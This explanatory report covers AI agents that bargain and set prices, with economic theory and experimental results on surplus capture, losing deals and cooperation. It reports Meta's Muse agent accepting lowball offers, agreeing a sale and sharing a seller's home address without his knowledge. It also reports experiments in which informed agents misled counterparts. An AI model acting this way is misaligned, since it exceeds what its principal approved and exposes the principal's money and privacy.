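# How AI agents bargain and set prices, and what to test before giving them authority

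## What is handed over when an AI agent bargains or sets prices?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model writes text and also takes actions, such as sending offers, placing orders or changing prices. Large firms use such agents to negotiate with suppliers, and during 2026 millions of consumers gained agents that can shop, haggle and sell for them. Economists use the word "principal" for the person or firm that an agent represents. The counterpart is the other party to the deal, which may be a person, another agent or a simple pricing program.

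A principal who delegates to an AI agent sets goals and limits in advance instead of deciding on each deal. The agent then makes offers, accepts or refuses counter-offers, and commits the principal to the result. Someone who wants a used laptop might set a ceiling of $400 and hear nothing more until a laptop arrives. A model that only advises can do almost the same work, including searching, comparing and drafting the counter-offer, but a person decides whether to send it. The difference in the software may be a single approval screen, but it matters much more to the principal because it lets a person reject bad advice before it costs anything. Without that approval, a bad commitment costs the principal money as soon as the agent makes it.

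The principal generally bears that cost. Revilla and Saenz write in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) that the company, not the software, is responsible when an AI tool makes a mistake. Banks have begun to hold consumers responsible in the same way. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo's updated terms make customers who give an agent their login solely responsible for anything it does.

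Price setting fits the same description, even though nobody haggles. A shop owner who lets an agent post prices has agreed in advance to sell at those prices to every customer who orders. If the software only suggests prices and the owner confirms each one, the owner still sets the prices.

Delegated authority is the set of commitments an agent may make without asking, and it can fall anywhere between advice and full delegation. Revilla and Saenz describe companies widening it in steps. At the assisted stage, a system from the legal software firm Luminance detects when a contract is due for renewal and drafts a new one, but does not send it to the supplier. Semi-autonomous systems can accept pre-approved clauses or move prices within fixed limits. At the shipping company Maersk, for example, AI negotiates and a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart has gone further for frequently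 purchased, low-margin items, letting AI settle replenishment terms with suppliers without human approval. People still set the rules and limits the agent works within, but they no longer review each contract, so an error in the rules affects every contract.

### Reservation prices, surplus and losing deals

Suppose a machine costs a seller 60 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still choose a deal over no deal. The seller should refuse anything below 60, and the buyer anything above 100.

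The surplus is the total gain the deal creates, here 100 − 60 = 40. The price divides that total between the seller and the buyer but doesn't change it. At a price of 85, the seller gains 25 and the buyer gains 15.

At 105, the buyer pays 5 more than the machine is worth. This is a losing deal, meaning that it leaves one party worse off than no deal, and economists call accepting it individually irrational. The trade still creates a surplus of 40, because the seller gains 45 and the buyer loses 5. A report that counts agreements or adds up the gains on both sides would therefore not show the buyer's loss.

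An agent can also do badly without accepting a losing deal. If a buyer's agent with a limit of 100 agrees to pay 85 when the seller would have settled for 70, it stays within its limit but gives away 15. That 15 is a forgone payoff, which is money or other value the agent could have obtained for its principal but didn't. If the agent instead rejected an offer of 95 and no better offer followed, it would forgo 5.

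All of this assumes that the principal can give the agent a reservation price, which is often hard. In *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of AI agents as market participants, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) say an agent may work from the wrong preferences either because the principal can't state them fully or because the agent misreads what the principal did state. They expect better models to reduce the misreading but leave much of the first problem in place. The difficulty depends on the transaction. Someone selling a home mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to know only how the seller would trade one for the other. Someone buying a home cares about light, parks, the number of bedrooms and the age of the building, and may be unaware of many of these preferences. The buyer's reservation price for a particular house has to reflect all of them,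 and an agent with the wrong figure can bargain well and still agree to a deal that leaves the buyer worse off.

### What theory predicts about the split

Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both parties better off. The usual starting point for working out which price a competent negotiator should expect is Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

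Equilibrium alone does not determine the price. Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price and trade only if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. If both write 85, neither wants to change, because a buyer who writes less loses the deal, and so does a seller who writes more. The same is true of 65, 95 and every other price in the range, so each is an equilibrium of this game.

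Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model gets a single answer by adding time. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, still call its alternating-offers framework canonical. One party proposes a split of the surplus, and the other either accepts or makes a counter-proposal in the next round. They alternate until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. A gain is worth less the later it comes, and the discount factor is the fraction of its value that remains after a delay of one round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. A more patient party has a higher discount factor.

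The solution takes only a few lines. Set the surplus to 1, and write d1 for the first proposer's discount factor and d2 for the responder's. Let x be the share the first proposer keeps whenever it is that party's turn to propose, and y the share the responder keeps when the turns are reversed. The responder can always refuse and collect y a round later, which is worth d2 × y today. An offer of exactly that much is enough, so x = 1 − d2 × y. The same reasoning from the other side gives y = 1 − d1 × x. Substituting the second equation into the first yields

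x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats, meaning threats a party would not want to carry out when the time came. The table applies the formula to the machine, with the buyer proposing first.

| Buyer's discount factor (d1) | Seller's discount factor (d2) | Buyer's share of the surplus | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | about 53% | about 79 |
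| 0.9 | 0.8 | about 71% | about 71 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | about 36% | about 86 |

Equally patient parties split the surplus almost evenly, with a small advantage for going first that disappears as both factors approach 1. If the seller's factor drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the buyer's share rises by 18 percentage points. The last row swaps the two factors, and going first doesn't make up for the buyer being less patient. In all of these cases the parties agree in the first round, so no delay occurs, but the price still depends on how much a delay would have hurt each side.

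The model assumes that each player knows the other's reservation price and patience, which is rarely true of a purchasing department. Liang and Xu explain that when one side has private information, the appropriate equilibrium changes, and delay can become a way to signal or to find out what the other side knows. Researchers can still use an equilibrium prediction like this one as a benchmark for what an agent achieved, and Liang and Xu use a more elaborate one in their audit of supply chain negotiations. Evaluating sellers who post prices against each other requires a different benchmark, from the theory of price competition.

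A language model bargaining on someone's behalf loses nothing by waiting, but its principal may be losing money every day. Liang and Xu therefore make a distinction that the 1982 model did not need, between the principal's real cost of delay and the discount factor written into the agent's prompt. The principal can set that discount factor to whatever seems advantageous.

### Where agents already bargain, buy and sell

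Supplier contracts are the most established use. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and the telecom company Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale and signing binding terms. People may still have been checking those terms at Maersk and Vodafone, because a year earlier Revilla and Saenz had placed both companies at the semi-autonomous stage, where people keep the critical decisions. AI agents also negotiate software purchases. In September Vertice (2026) launched an agent called Ana and said that it had already negotiated $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations. That is an average of at most $125,000 each, well above the size of minor purchases, but the total is the vendor's own figure for the volume handled and doesn't show how good the deals were.

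For consumers, the big change of 2026 was Muse, an agent that Meta released in the US on September 22. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse can browse, choose and check out, and that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. But more than 10 million people in the US and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half, Meta told NPR. One of them, a retired man in Houston, had it cancel one subscription by phone and bargain another down, which together saved about $500 a year.

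AI agents still spend very little. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total for the same days a year earlier was $40 billion, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. Stripe is only one processor, and its head of economic research pointed out that the technology was three months old.

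Shops can also decide how much an agent may do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found the shopping channel QVC letting agents complete purchases, the fashion group Tapestry keeping them off its own checkout, and Amazon blocking outside agents altogether. Walmart, by contrast with Amazon, announced profiles in October that let a shopper authorise a particular agent and either set a spending limit or require approval for each transaction, as reported in KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. A spending limit alone delegates purchasing decisions to the agent, while an approval requirement leaves them with the shopper and limits the agent to advice.

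On the selling side, Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Muse can also answer buyers. In late September, it agreed a price with a buyer for a keyboard that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed on Facebook Marketplace. It then gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, all while Robb was away and unaware. Robb also said that the agent had accepted lowball offers without seeking approval, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026).

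It is not obvious that Muse exceeded its authority. In the first days after the incident, Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that Muse might have been acting on permission it already had. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later reported Robb's explanation that a standing message setting had let the agent proceed, although Robb had expected to approve any visit first. On that account, permission to reply to messages also allowed Muse to strike a bargain. Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions such as making a purchase, but that example leaves it unclear whether agreeing to sell something counts.

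### Why delegate, and what the principal cannot see

The economic argument for handing over this authority is that it could reduce transaction costs, the expense of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Much of that expense is human time. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could do much of this work at very low marginal cost, for instance by requesting many quotes at once. They also argue that people will sensibly use an agent whose decisions are no better than their own, or even somewhat worse, if it saves enough effort.

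An agent can be worth using even if it bargains worse than the buyer would. Suppose the buyer could talk the price down from 85 to 75 by spending an afternoon on the phone, but values the afternoon at 20, so haggling is not worth it. An agent that costs 1 to run and gets only half that discount, bringing the price to 80, still leaves the buyer 4 better off than paying 85.

Walmart had this problem on a large scale. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, it has more than 100,000 suppliers, and around a fifth of them had signed standard terms that often nobody negotiated, because hiring more human buyers would have cost more than the value they added. Walmart adopted a negotiating chatbot. Its maker, Pactum, said it could deal with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved Walmart 3% on average, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate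 cost, purchase terms with vendors*. For contracts like these, the realistic alternative to an agent was no negotiation at all, which is easy to improve on.

Choices that make sense for each principal may still harm the market. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which have become so easy to send that many firms report receiving several times more than in previous years. Agents that request a quote from every supplier in the country could similarly multiply the requests that sales departments receive.

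A more basic worry is that the principal sees the deal the agent made but not the better one it missed. A spending limit of 100 will stop a purchase at 105, but it will allow one at 85 whether the seller's lowest price was 84 or 61, and the receipt will be identical. Pactum's 3% saving does not reveal this loss either, because a saving compares the new price with an earlier or expected one, not with the lowest price the supplier would have accepted. Nor do the losses average out if they come from a habit of the model. Liang and Xu note that automation scales systematic errors across transactions along with the gains. An agent that concedes slightly too early will do so with all 2,000 suppliers. Measuring the loss requires knowing both sides' reservation prices. Suppliers keep theirs private, so the clearest measurements come from experiments in which researchers assign both values.

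## How close do AI agents come to the best deal available?

Liang and Xu measured how much of the best available outcome agents reached in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides bargain over how much to order and what to pay, which is closer to real procurement than splitting a fixed sum. A poor contract can therefore shrink the surplus as well as divide it badly.

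### A contract with one hidden fact

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit. A buyer resells it at $60 and gets nothing for unsold units. Demand averages about 80 units for a high-demand buyer and about 40 for a low-demand buyer, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. The buyer knows which type it is, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

The agents negotiate two numbers, an order quantity and a total payment. They take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's model, but after ten rounds without agreement both get nothing. Both agents know each side's discount factor.

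An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best quantity is therefore 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one. After allowing for the chance that demand falls short, the surplus is about $2,161 in the first case and $961 in the second.

A high-demand buyer may want to pass as a low-demand one so that the seller thinks there is less surplus to share. Liang and Xu's formulas show when this is profitable. Suppose the buyer proposes first and both discount factors are 0.9, so that the buyer keeps about 53% of the surplus. An honest high-demand buyer earns about $1,137. If it asks for the low-demand contract instead, it earns only $745: the $506 that a low-demand buyer would make, plus about $239 because it is almost certain to sell all 40 units. But if the buyer's discount factor is only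 0.4, its share drops to about 16%, and it earns $338 by being honest and $390 by pretending. A real low-demand buyer then has to order slightly fewer than 40 units, just few enough that a high-demand buyer would not want to copy it.

Economists call the solution to such a game a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each party does the best it can given its beliefs about the other, and updates those beliefs correctly from the offers it sees. Liang and Xu took the solution for games in which the seller opens from an earlier operations research model, and derived the solution for games in which the buyer opens themselves. When the buyer opens, its offer reveals whether its demand is high or low, and the seller accepts at once. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. Agreement takes an average of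 1.25 rounds across all the cases.

### Good contracts, reached slowly

The main results come from 2,160 negotiations in self-play, where a model bargains with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. Most of the missing 4.6 percentage points came from contracts with the wrong quantity. For example, high-demand buyers ordered 74 units on average instead of 80. Failed negotiations accounted for 1.1 points.

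The agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because a profitable contract existed in every one of these negotiations. No agent had a good reason to walk away, so an agent that was simply inclined to agree would have scored well.

The agents' main weakness was slow bargaining. They took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice the benchmark. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit agreed in round three keeps 81% of its value, but with a factor of 0.4 it keeps only 16%. The agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the patience settings. On average, they captured 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark.

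Part of the delay came from how sellers opened. They asked for 60.5 units on average, which is about halfway between the best quantities for the two buyer types and suits neither. A seller following the equilibrium would make an offer that the two types answer differently, and so learn which one it faced. Buyers who opened revealed their type much more clearly, with average first orders of 77.8 units for the high-demand type and 41.6 for the low. Yet their negotiations took just as long, because the agents then haggled over the price. The prompt may have encouraged this. Both agents had instructions saying that the proposer gets the larger share and that whoever rejects an offer proposes next, which is a reason to reject a decent offer. Liang and Xu do not measure the effect of that wording.

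They sort the models into three tiers: each provider's flagship, a mid-tier model, and a baseline from an earlier generation.

| Tier | Average rounds | Surplus captured before delay | Surplus left after delay | Losing deals, as a share of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

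Flagship models took the most rounds and found the best contracts. According to Liang and Xu, these models use the rounds to search. They propose terms, see what the other side refuses and adjust, while weaker models tend to settle early on something roughly right. Searching is worthwhile if each extra round reduces the deal's value only slightly. At the discount factors in the experiment, the extra rounds cancelled the whole advantage, and the three tiers finished within three points of each other.

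The tier averages also hide large differences between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3% of the surplus after delay, the best result of the nine. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, captured 98.7% before delay but took 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8%, the worst. More computation per turn helps a little. When Liang and Xu raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from low to high, it took 2.53 rounds instead of 2.95 and kept 78.5% of the surplus instead of 70.7%.

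The form of the conversation had a modest effect. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers instead of written messages, agreement fell to 96.4% and the surplus captured before delay fell to 92.8%. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that a structured protocol for offers raised agreement to 100% for both models they tested, from about 97% and 93% in free dialogue. They ran 30 trials per condition, so each model made only one or two extra deals.

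### Losing deals

Liang and Xu instructed both agents not to accept a contract that would lose them money. In self-play, 6.5% of agreements broke that rule, and 97% of those involved a baseline model. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this left a small profit margin. Its expected revenue was $2,161, so it stood to lose $239. A seller agreed to supply 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that the price covered its costs, which were $1,350.

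Buyers made about four fifths of these mistakes. That is plausible, because a seller only has to multiply its unit cost by the quantity, while a buyer has to work out expected sales under uncertain demand. Both buyers and sellers had the formula they needed, but either miscalculated or did not check the result. A few lines of ordinary software could check it, and Liang and Xu conclude that weaker models should not negotiate without such a check. The problem is hard to see in total surplus, which fell by just 0.6 points because of losing deals.

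Reasoning ability, rather than price or size, may explain why some models make more losing deals than others. Two of the three baseline models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, answer without first working through the problem at length, and 36.2% and 20.0% of their agreements were losing deals. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasons first, and its rate was 2.9%. But the first two models are also the oldest in the study, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

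The flagships' 0.0% also doesn't rule out occasional losing deals. It comes from 720 negotiations, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.4% would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no losing deal in that many. At that rate, a firm negotiating with 2,000 suppliers would expect eight bad contracts. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different providers, three of the 1,440 negotiations did end in a losing deal, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

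A stronger counterpart can make the problem much worse. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models over items from Craigslist and Amazon. Each side had a private price limit, and in a third of the cases the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than with no deal. These cases test whether an agent can walk away, which Liang and Xu's game does not.

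Most agents walked away most of the time. As sellers, the five models accepted a losing price in 0% to 2.3% of these cases, averaged over all their opponents. But when the buyer was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, even though the prompt required agents to calculate their gain before deciding. Sellers running on o3 never sold at a loss. Testing GPT-4.1 only against milder opponents would have greatly understated its risk of selling at a loss to o3.

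### Who gets the surplus

In Liang and Xu's self-play runs, the buyer's average share was about 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The most extreme split was with Qwen3-Max, where the buyer took 91%, or about $1,405 per deal against $131 for the seller.

Qwen3-Max's high buyer share in self-play could equally mean that it is a very good buyer or a very bad seller, because the same model plays both sides. To separate these explanations, Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different providers and then swapped their roles. If two models were equally good at bargaining, the swap would leave the buyer's share unchanged.

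| Pair | Buyer's share | Buyer's share with roles swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 79.0% when Qwen sells | 61.2% when Gemini sells | 17.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% when GPT sells | 43.0% when Gemini sells | 11.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 66.4% when Qwen sells | 59.1% when GPT sells | 7.3 points |

Qwen3-Max was a weak seller, keeping only 27% of the surplus on average against the other two. Gemini 3 Pro did best in both roles, even though it split the surplus almost evenly when it played against itself. On a high-demand contract, a difference of 17.8 points is worth about $385. Pairing a stronger and a weaker model from the same provider had a similar effect. GPT-5.2 took 52% of the surplus when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini took 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2.

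This may be because, in the transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to respond with its cost plus a small margin. Bergemann and colleagues measured such behavior more systematically. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. Then o3 made fairly large concessions, captured 77% of the surplus, and reached a deal in 95.6% of the cases where one was possible.

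Conceding quickly went badly for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer. In each round, it raised its bid by about 67% of the gap between that bid and its limit, compared with 47% for o3. With a limit of 100 and an opening bid of 40, Flash would next bid about 80 and o3 about 68. Flash captured only 24% of the surplus as a buyer. It also closed the fewest deals, 86.4%, so its concessions did not lead to more agreements.

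With five models, it is hard to tell which habit caused which result. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and got a large share, 73%, but had the lowest deal rate of any seller, so tougher bargaining can lead to fewer deals. All the prompts also advised aggressive openings and shrinking concessions, so Bergemann and colleagues were partly observing how well each model carried out the same advice.

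Information may also give an agent an advantage, but the agents tested used it poorly. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both newer than the OpenAI and Google flagships in Liang and Xu's study. In each round both agents named a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. A deal was possible in every case, and the agents reached one 97.5% to 100% of the time.

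In some runs, only one agent knew the other's price limit. In theory, this agent should get most of the surplus, but with all five models it got less than half. When Claude Opus 4.7 sold to a copy of itself and only the seller knew both limits, the seller got 28% of the surplus and the buyer 69%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed agent starting from an ambitious price and the informed agent moving towards it. According to another model that rated the transcripts, the informed agents also tended to mislead their counterparts or hold back facts. This did not improve their results.

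In Liang and Xu's study, the buyers had private information about demand and captured 53.5% of the surplus on average, a little more than the theoretical benchmark of 45.2%. That average depends heavily on the Qwen models, and OpenAI's buyers fell short of the benchmark. Knowing more than the counterpart does not reliably help these agents, so giving an agent extra market data may not improve its prices.

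### The patience a principal writes into the prompt

The discount factors influenced the split, but much less than theory predicts.

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in the benchmark | Buyer's share in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | about 91% | 70.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | about 51% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | about 25% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | about 13% | 40.2% |

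Between the first row and the last, the benchmark share falls by 78 points and the agents' share by 31. Lowering the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share barely changed. The agents seem to tend towards an even split whatever their bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the pattern of offers. The four models they studied opened with extreme offers and aimed for fixed points regardless of leverage.

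Shah and colleagues also report that better models do not negotiate better. This conflicts less with Liang and Xu's results than it seems to, because the two teams measured different things. Liang and Xu found that flagship models were better at finding the right quantity and avoiding losses, whereas Shah and colleagues looked at the timing and rigidity of concessions. The two sets of results broadly agree on how models adapt to leverage.

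Liang and Xu report that patience explains 90% of the variation in the split that came from the four factors they compared (patience, model tier, the buyer's type and who proposes first). Together, these factors account for about 15% of all the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounts for nearly 14 of those 15 points. The rest comes from chance and everything outside the four factors, including the provider, so the 90% does not show that patience matters more than the choice of provider. In self-play, patience and provider had about the same effect, since the average gap between Qwen and OpenAI was 30 points. Patience mattered more when flagship models from different providers met, shifting the buyer's share by about 35 points, compared with 7 to 18 from swapping roles.

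Liang and Xu also tested whether a principal does best to put its true discount factor in the prompt. They tried 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for one side, kept the other side at 0.9, and calculated profits using the principal's true factor. For sellers whose true factor was 0.9, the true value gave the best average result with all nine models. Buyers with the same true factor earned more with five of the nine models when the prompt understated their patience. Bargaining theory would suggest the opposite. The sources of these gains varied by model and included faster deals and more frequent deals. When the true factor was 0.7, most seller models did better with 0.9 in the prompt.

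For buyers with a real discount factor of 0.9, the best setting was worth about $75 more per deal than the true one, averaged over models and conditions. This probably overstates what a firm would gain, because Liang and Xu picked the best setting for each case after seeing the results. Both agents in the experiment could also read both discount factors, so the buyer automatically believed a seller who claimed to be patient. The bigger obstacle in practice is that real counterparts can't see such a number, and Liang and Xu did not test what happens when patience is private.

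### What the experiment made easier or harder

The 21% to 34% loss from delay depends on how much value a deal is assumed to lose each round. Agents exchange offers in seconds, and a few more seconds make no difference to a purchasing department. If a person has to approve every counter-offer, three rounds could take a week. Liang and Xu treat their discount factors as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses, and point out that commercial systems such as Pactum's do not give agents a discount factor. When they removed it from the prompt, negotiations grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, but the agents captured the same share of the surplus. OpenAI's models still favoured sellers and Alibaba's still favoured buyers.

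Liang and Xu also left out the safeguards that a company would normally add, such as approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off. The agents therefore look worse at avoiding unprofitable deals than a well-built product would, because a simple profit check would catch those deals. But neither that check nor a spending limit would stop a seller from settling for 27% of the surplus.

The experiment's prompts gave each agent the exact formula for its own profit, so it never had to decide what a deal was worth. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) gives agents much less of this help. It turns the board game *Sidereal Confluence* into a test in which several agents trade resources, convert them into other resources, and bid for assets that bring returns in later turns. An agent's score is the value of what it holds at the end. The rules list approximate values for each resource, but a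 resource's actual value to an agent depends on what the agent can produce and buy with it.

Stronger models generally scored higher, which agrees with Liang and Xu's finding on value creation. When every player used the same model, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini did poorly. GLM-4.7 was also weak despite being fairly recent, so newer models are not always better traders. All the models could follow the rules and submit valid trades, but they often misjudged prices. GPT-4o-mini traded three units of Industry, with a listed value of 3, for one Ship with a listed value of 1, and judged this a very good deal. Claude Opus 4 advertised an offer of two Food for one Ship as fair value.

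Some of these trades may have been less foolish than they look. Ships are the currency for the auctions, and an agent that needs one more to win a valuable asset could reasonably pay more than a ship's listed value. But the agents that Feng and colleagues quote generally described the trades as good or fair at face value, rather than giving this reason. The examples come from a selective reading of the game records, so they show that such mistakes occur but not how often.

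The agents also planned badly over several turns. They tended to save resources and make sensible-looking trades each turn while failing to buy productive assets early, when those assets had the most time to produce returns. A single negotiation like Liang and Xu's would not reveal this. Feng and colleagues also found that the agents bargained passively. In one game, an agent held a scarce resource that several other players wanted but accepted the first reasonable offer without countering or asking anyone else to bid.

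## Do AI agents give up money they could have kept?

In the negotiations described so far, agents often gave up money they could have kept, as Qwen3-Max did when it was selling. How a principal should respond depends on why the agent conceded, and there are at least four possible causes.

An agent that gives up money may have made a mistake, either by miscalculating or by failing to act on a correct calculation. It may prefer fairness or cooperation, which here means only that it consistently accepts less so that the other side gets more. It may have accepted less at first to gain more later. Or its instructions may not have asked for maximum profit, so it pursued some other goal, such as closing the deal.

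A seller's agent that accepts 70 when the buyer would have paid 85 may have misjudged the buyer, treated 70 as fair, hoped for repeat orders or understood its job as making a sale. Researchers can't tell which from a single deal, but they can separate these causes by changing one condition and checking whether the concession disappears.

| Cause | When the concession should disappear |
|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent gets a correct calculation and acts on it |
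| Preference for fairness or cooperation | Nobody else gains from the concession |
| Investment | The counterpart has no later chance to repay it |
| Instructions | The prompt says that only the principal's profit counts |

The tests overlap because an agent with a stable preference for fairness might still drop it on request. If a new instruction stops the agent from conceding, that doesn't prove the preference never existed. This hardly matters to a principal, because one sentence in the prompt solves the problem either way.

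### The prisoner's dilemma and its last round

The usual game for such tests is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's points, and the other player faces the same payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating.

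When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating in one round can earn an agent more in later rounds. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. If the agent cooperates in one round, the program will cooperate in the next.

| Agent's play | Total points |
|---|---|
| Defects in every round | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
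| Cooperates in every round | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Cooperates for nine rounds, then defects | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 |

An agent that cooperates in the last round here gives up 2 points and has no later round to earn them back. If it knows the game is ending, it can't be cooperating to gain more points later.

Backward induction extends this reasoning to the whole game. If both players will defect in round ten whatever happens, nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a step-by-step proof for a similar game, in which a donor decides whether to give something up to help someone else. The argument depends on both players reasoning this way. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects from the start forgoes 18 points, compared with 2 for an agent that cooperates to the end.

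The players must also know which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which used backward induction to judge cooperation in a 15-round game even though the players did not know when the game would end. Cooperation can be an equilibrium under those conditions, so the observed cooperation rates of 89% to 95% were not evidence of poor reasoning.

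### Which models cooperate to the end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 25 models from seven developers, playing 38 games in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten, and labeled the options with neutral letters.

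The models behaved similarly in competitive games such as auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
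| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro did what an investor would do, cooperating more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 did not react to the last round. Its cooperation had declined earlier in response to its opponents, some of which were programs that always defected. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its 57% cooperation rate in round ten therefore probably combines near-complete cooperation with opponents that cooperated and almost none with those that defected.

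Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning even in round ten, but concedes that they may just not apply backward induction. The instructions could also be the cause, because Affonso's sample prompt gives the rules and the history and asks for a choice without telling the model to score as many points as it can. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not do so at scale. The last-round result rules out investment for Opus 4.6 but leaves the other three causes open.

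The exact percentages are also uncertain. Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only scripted opponents, and they played each opponent once in each game, which gave 72 games for Opus. The percentages pool all the cooperation games. In one, players who take too much destroy a shared resource, so restraint there isn't always a sacrifice.

A model may also react to the general type of game without working out what the current round is worth. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested small open models in a game where players contribute to a common pot. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not cut their contributions in the last round. These models are far weaker than Opus 4.6, so the finding may not apply to it.

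### Cooperation changes between versions

Affonso also found that cooperation rates change between generations of the same product. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3.

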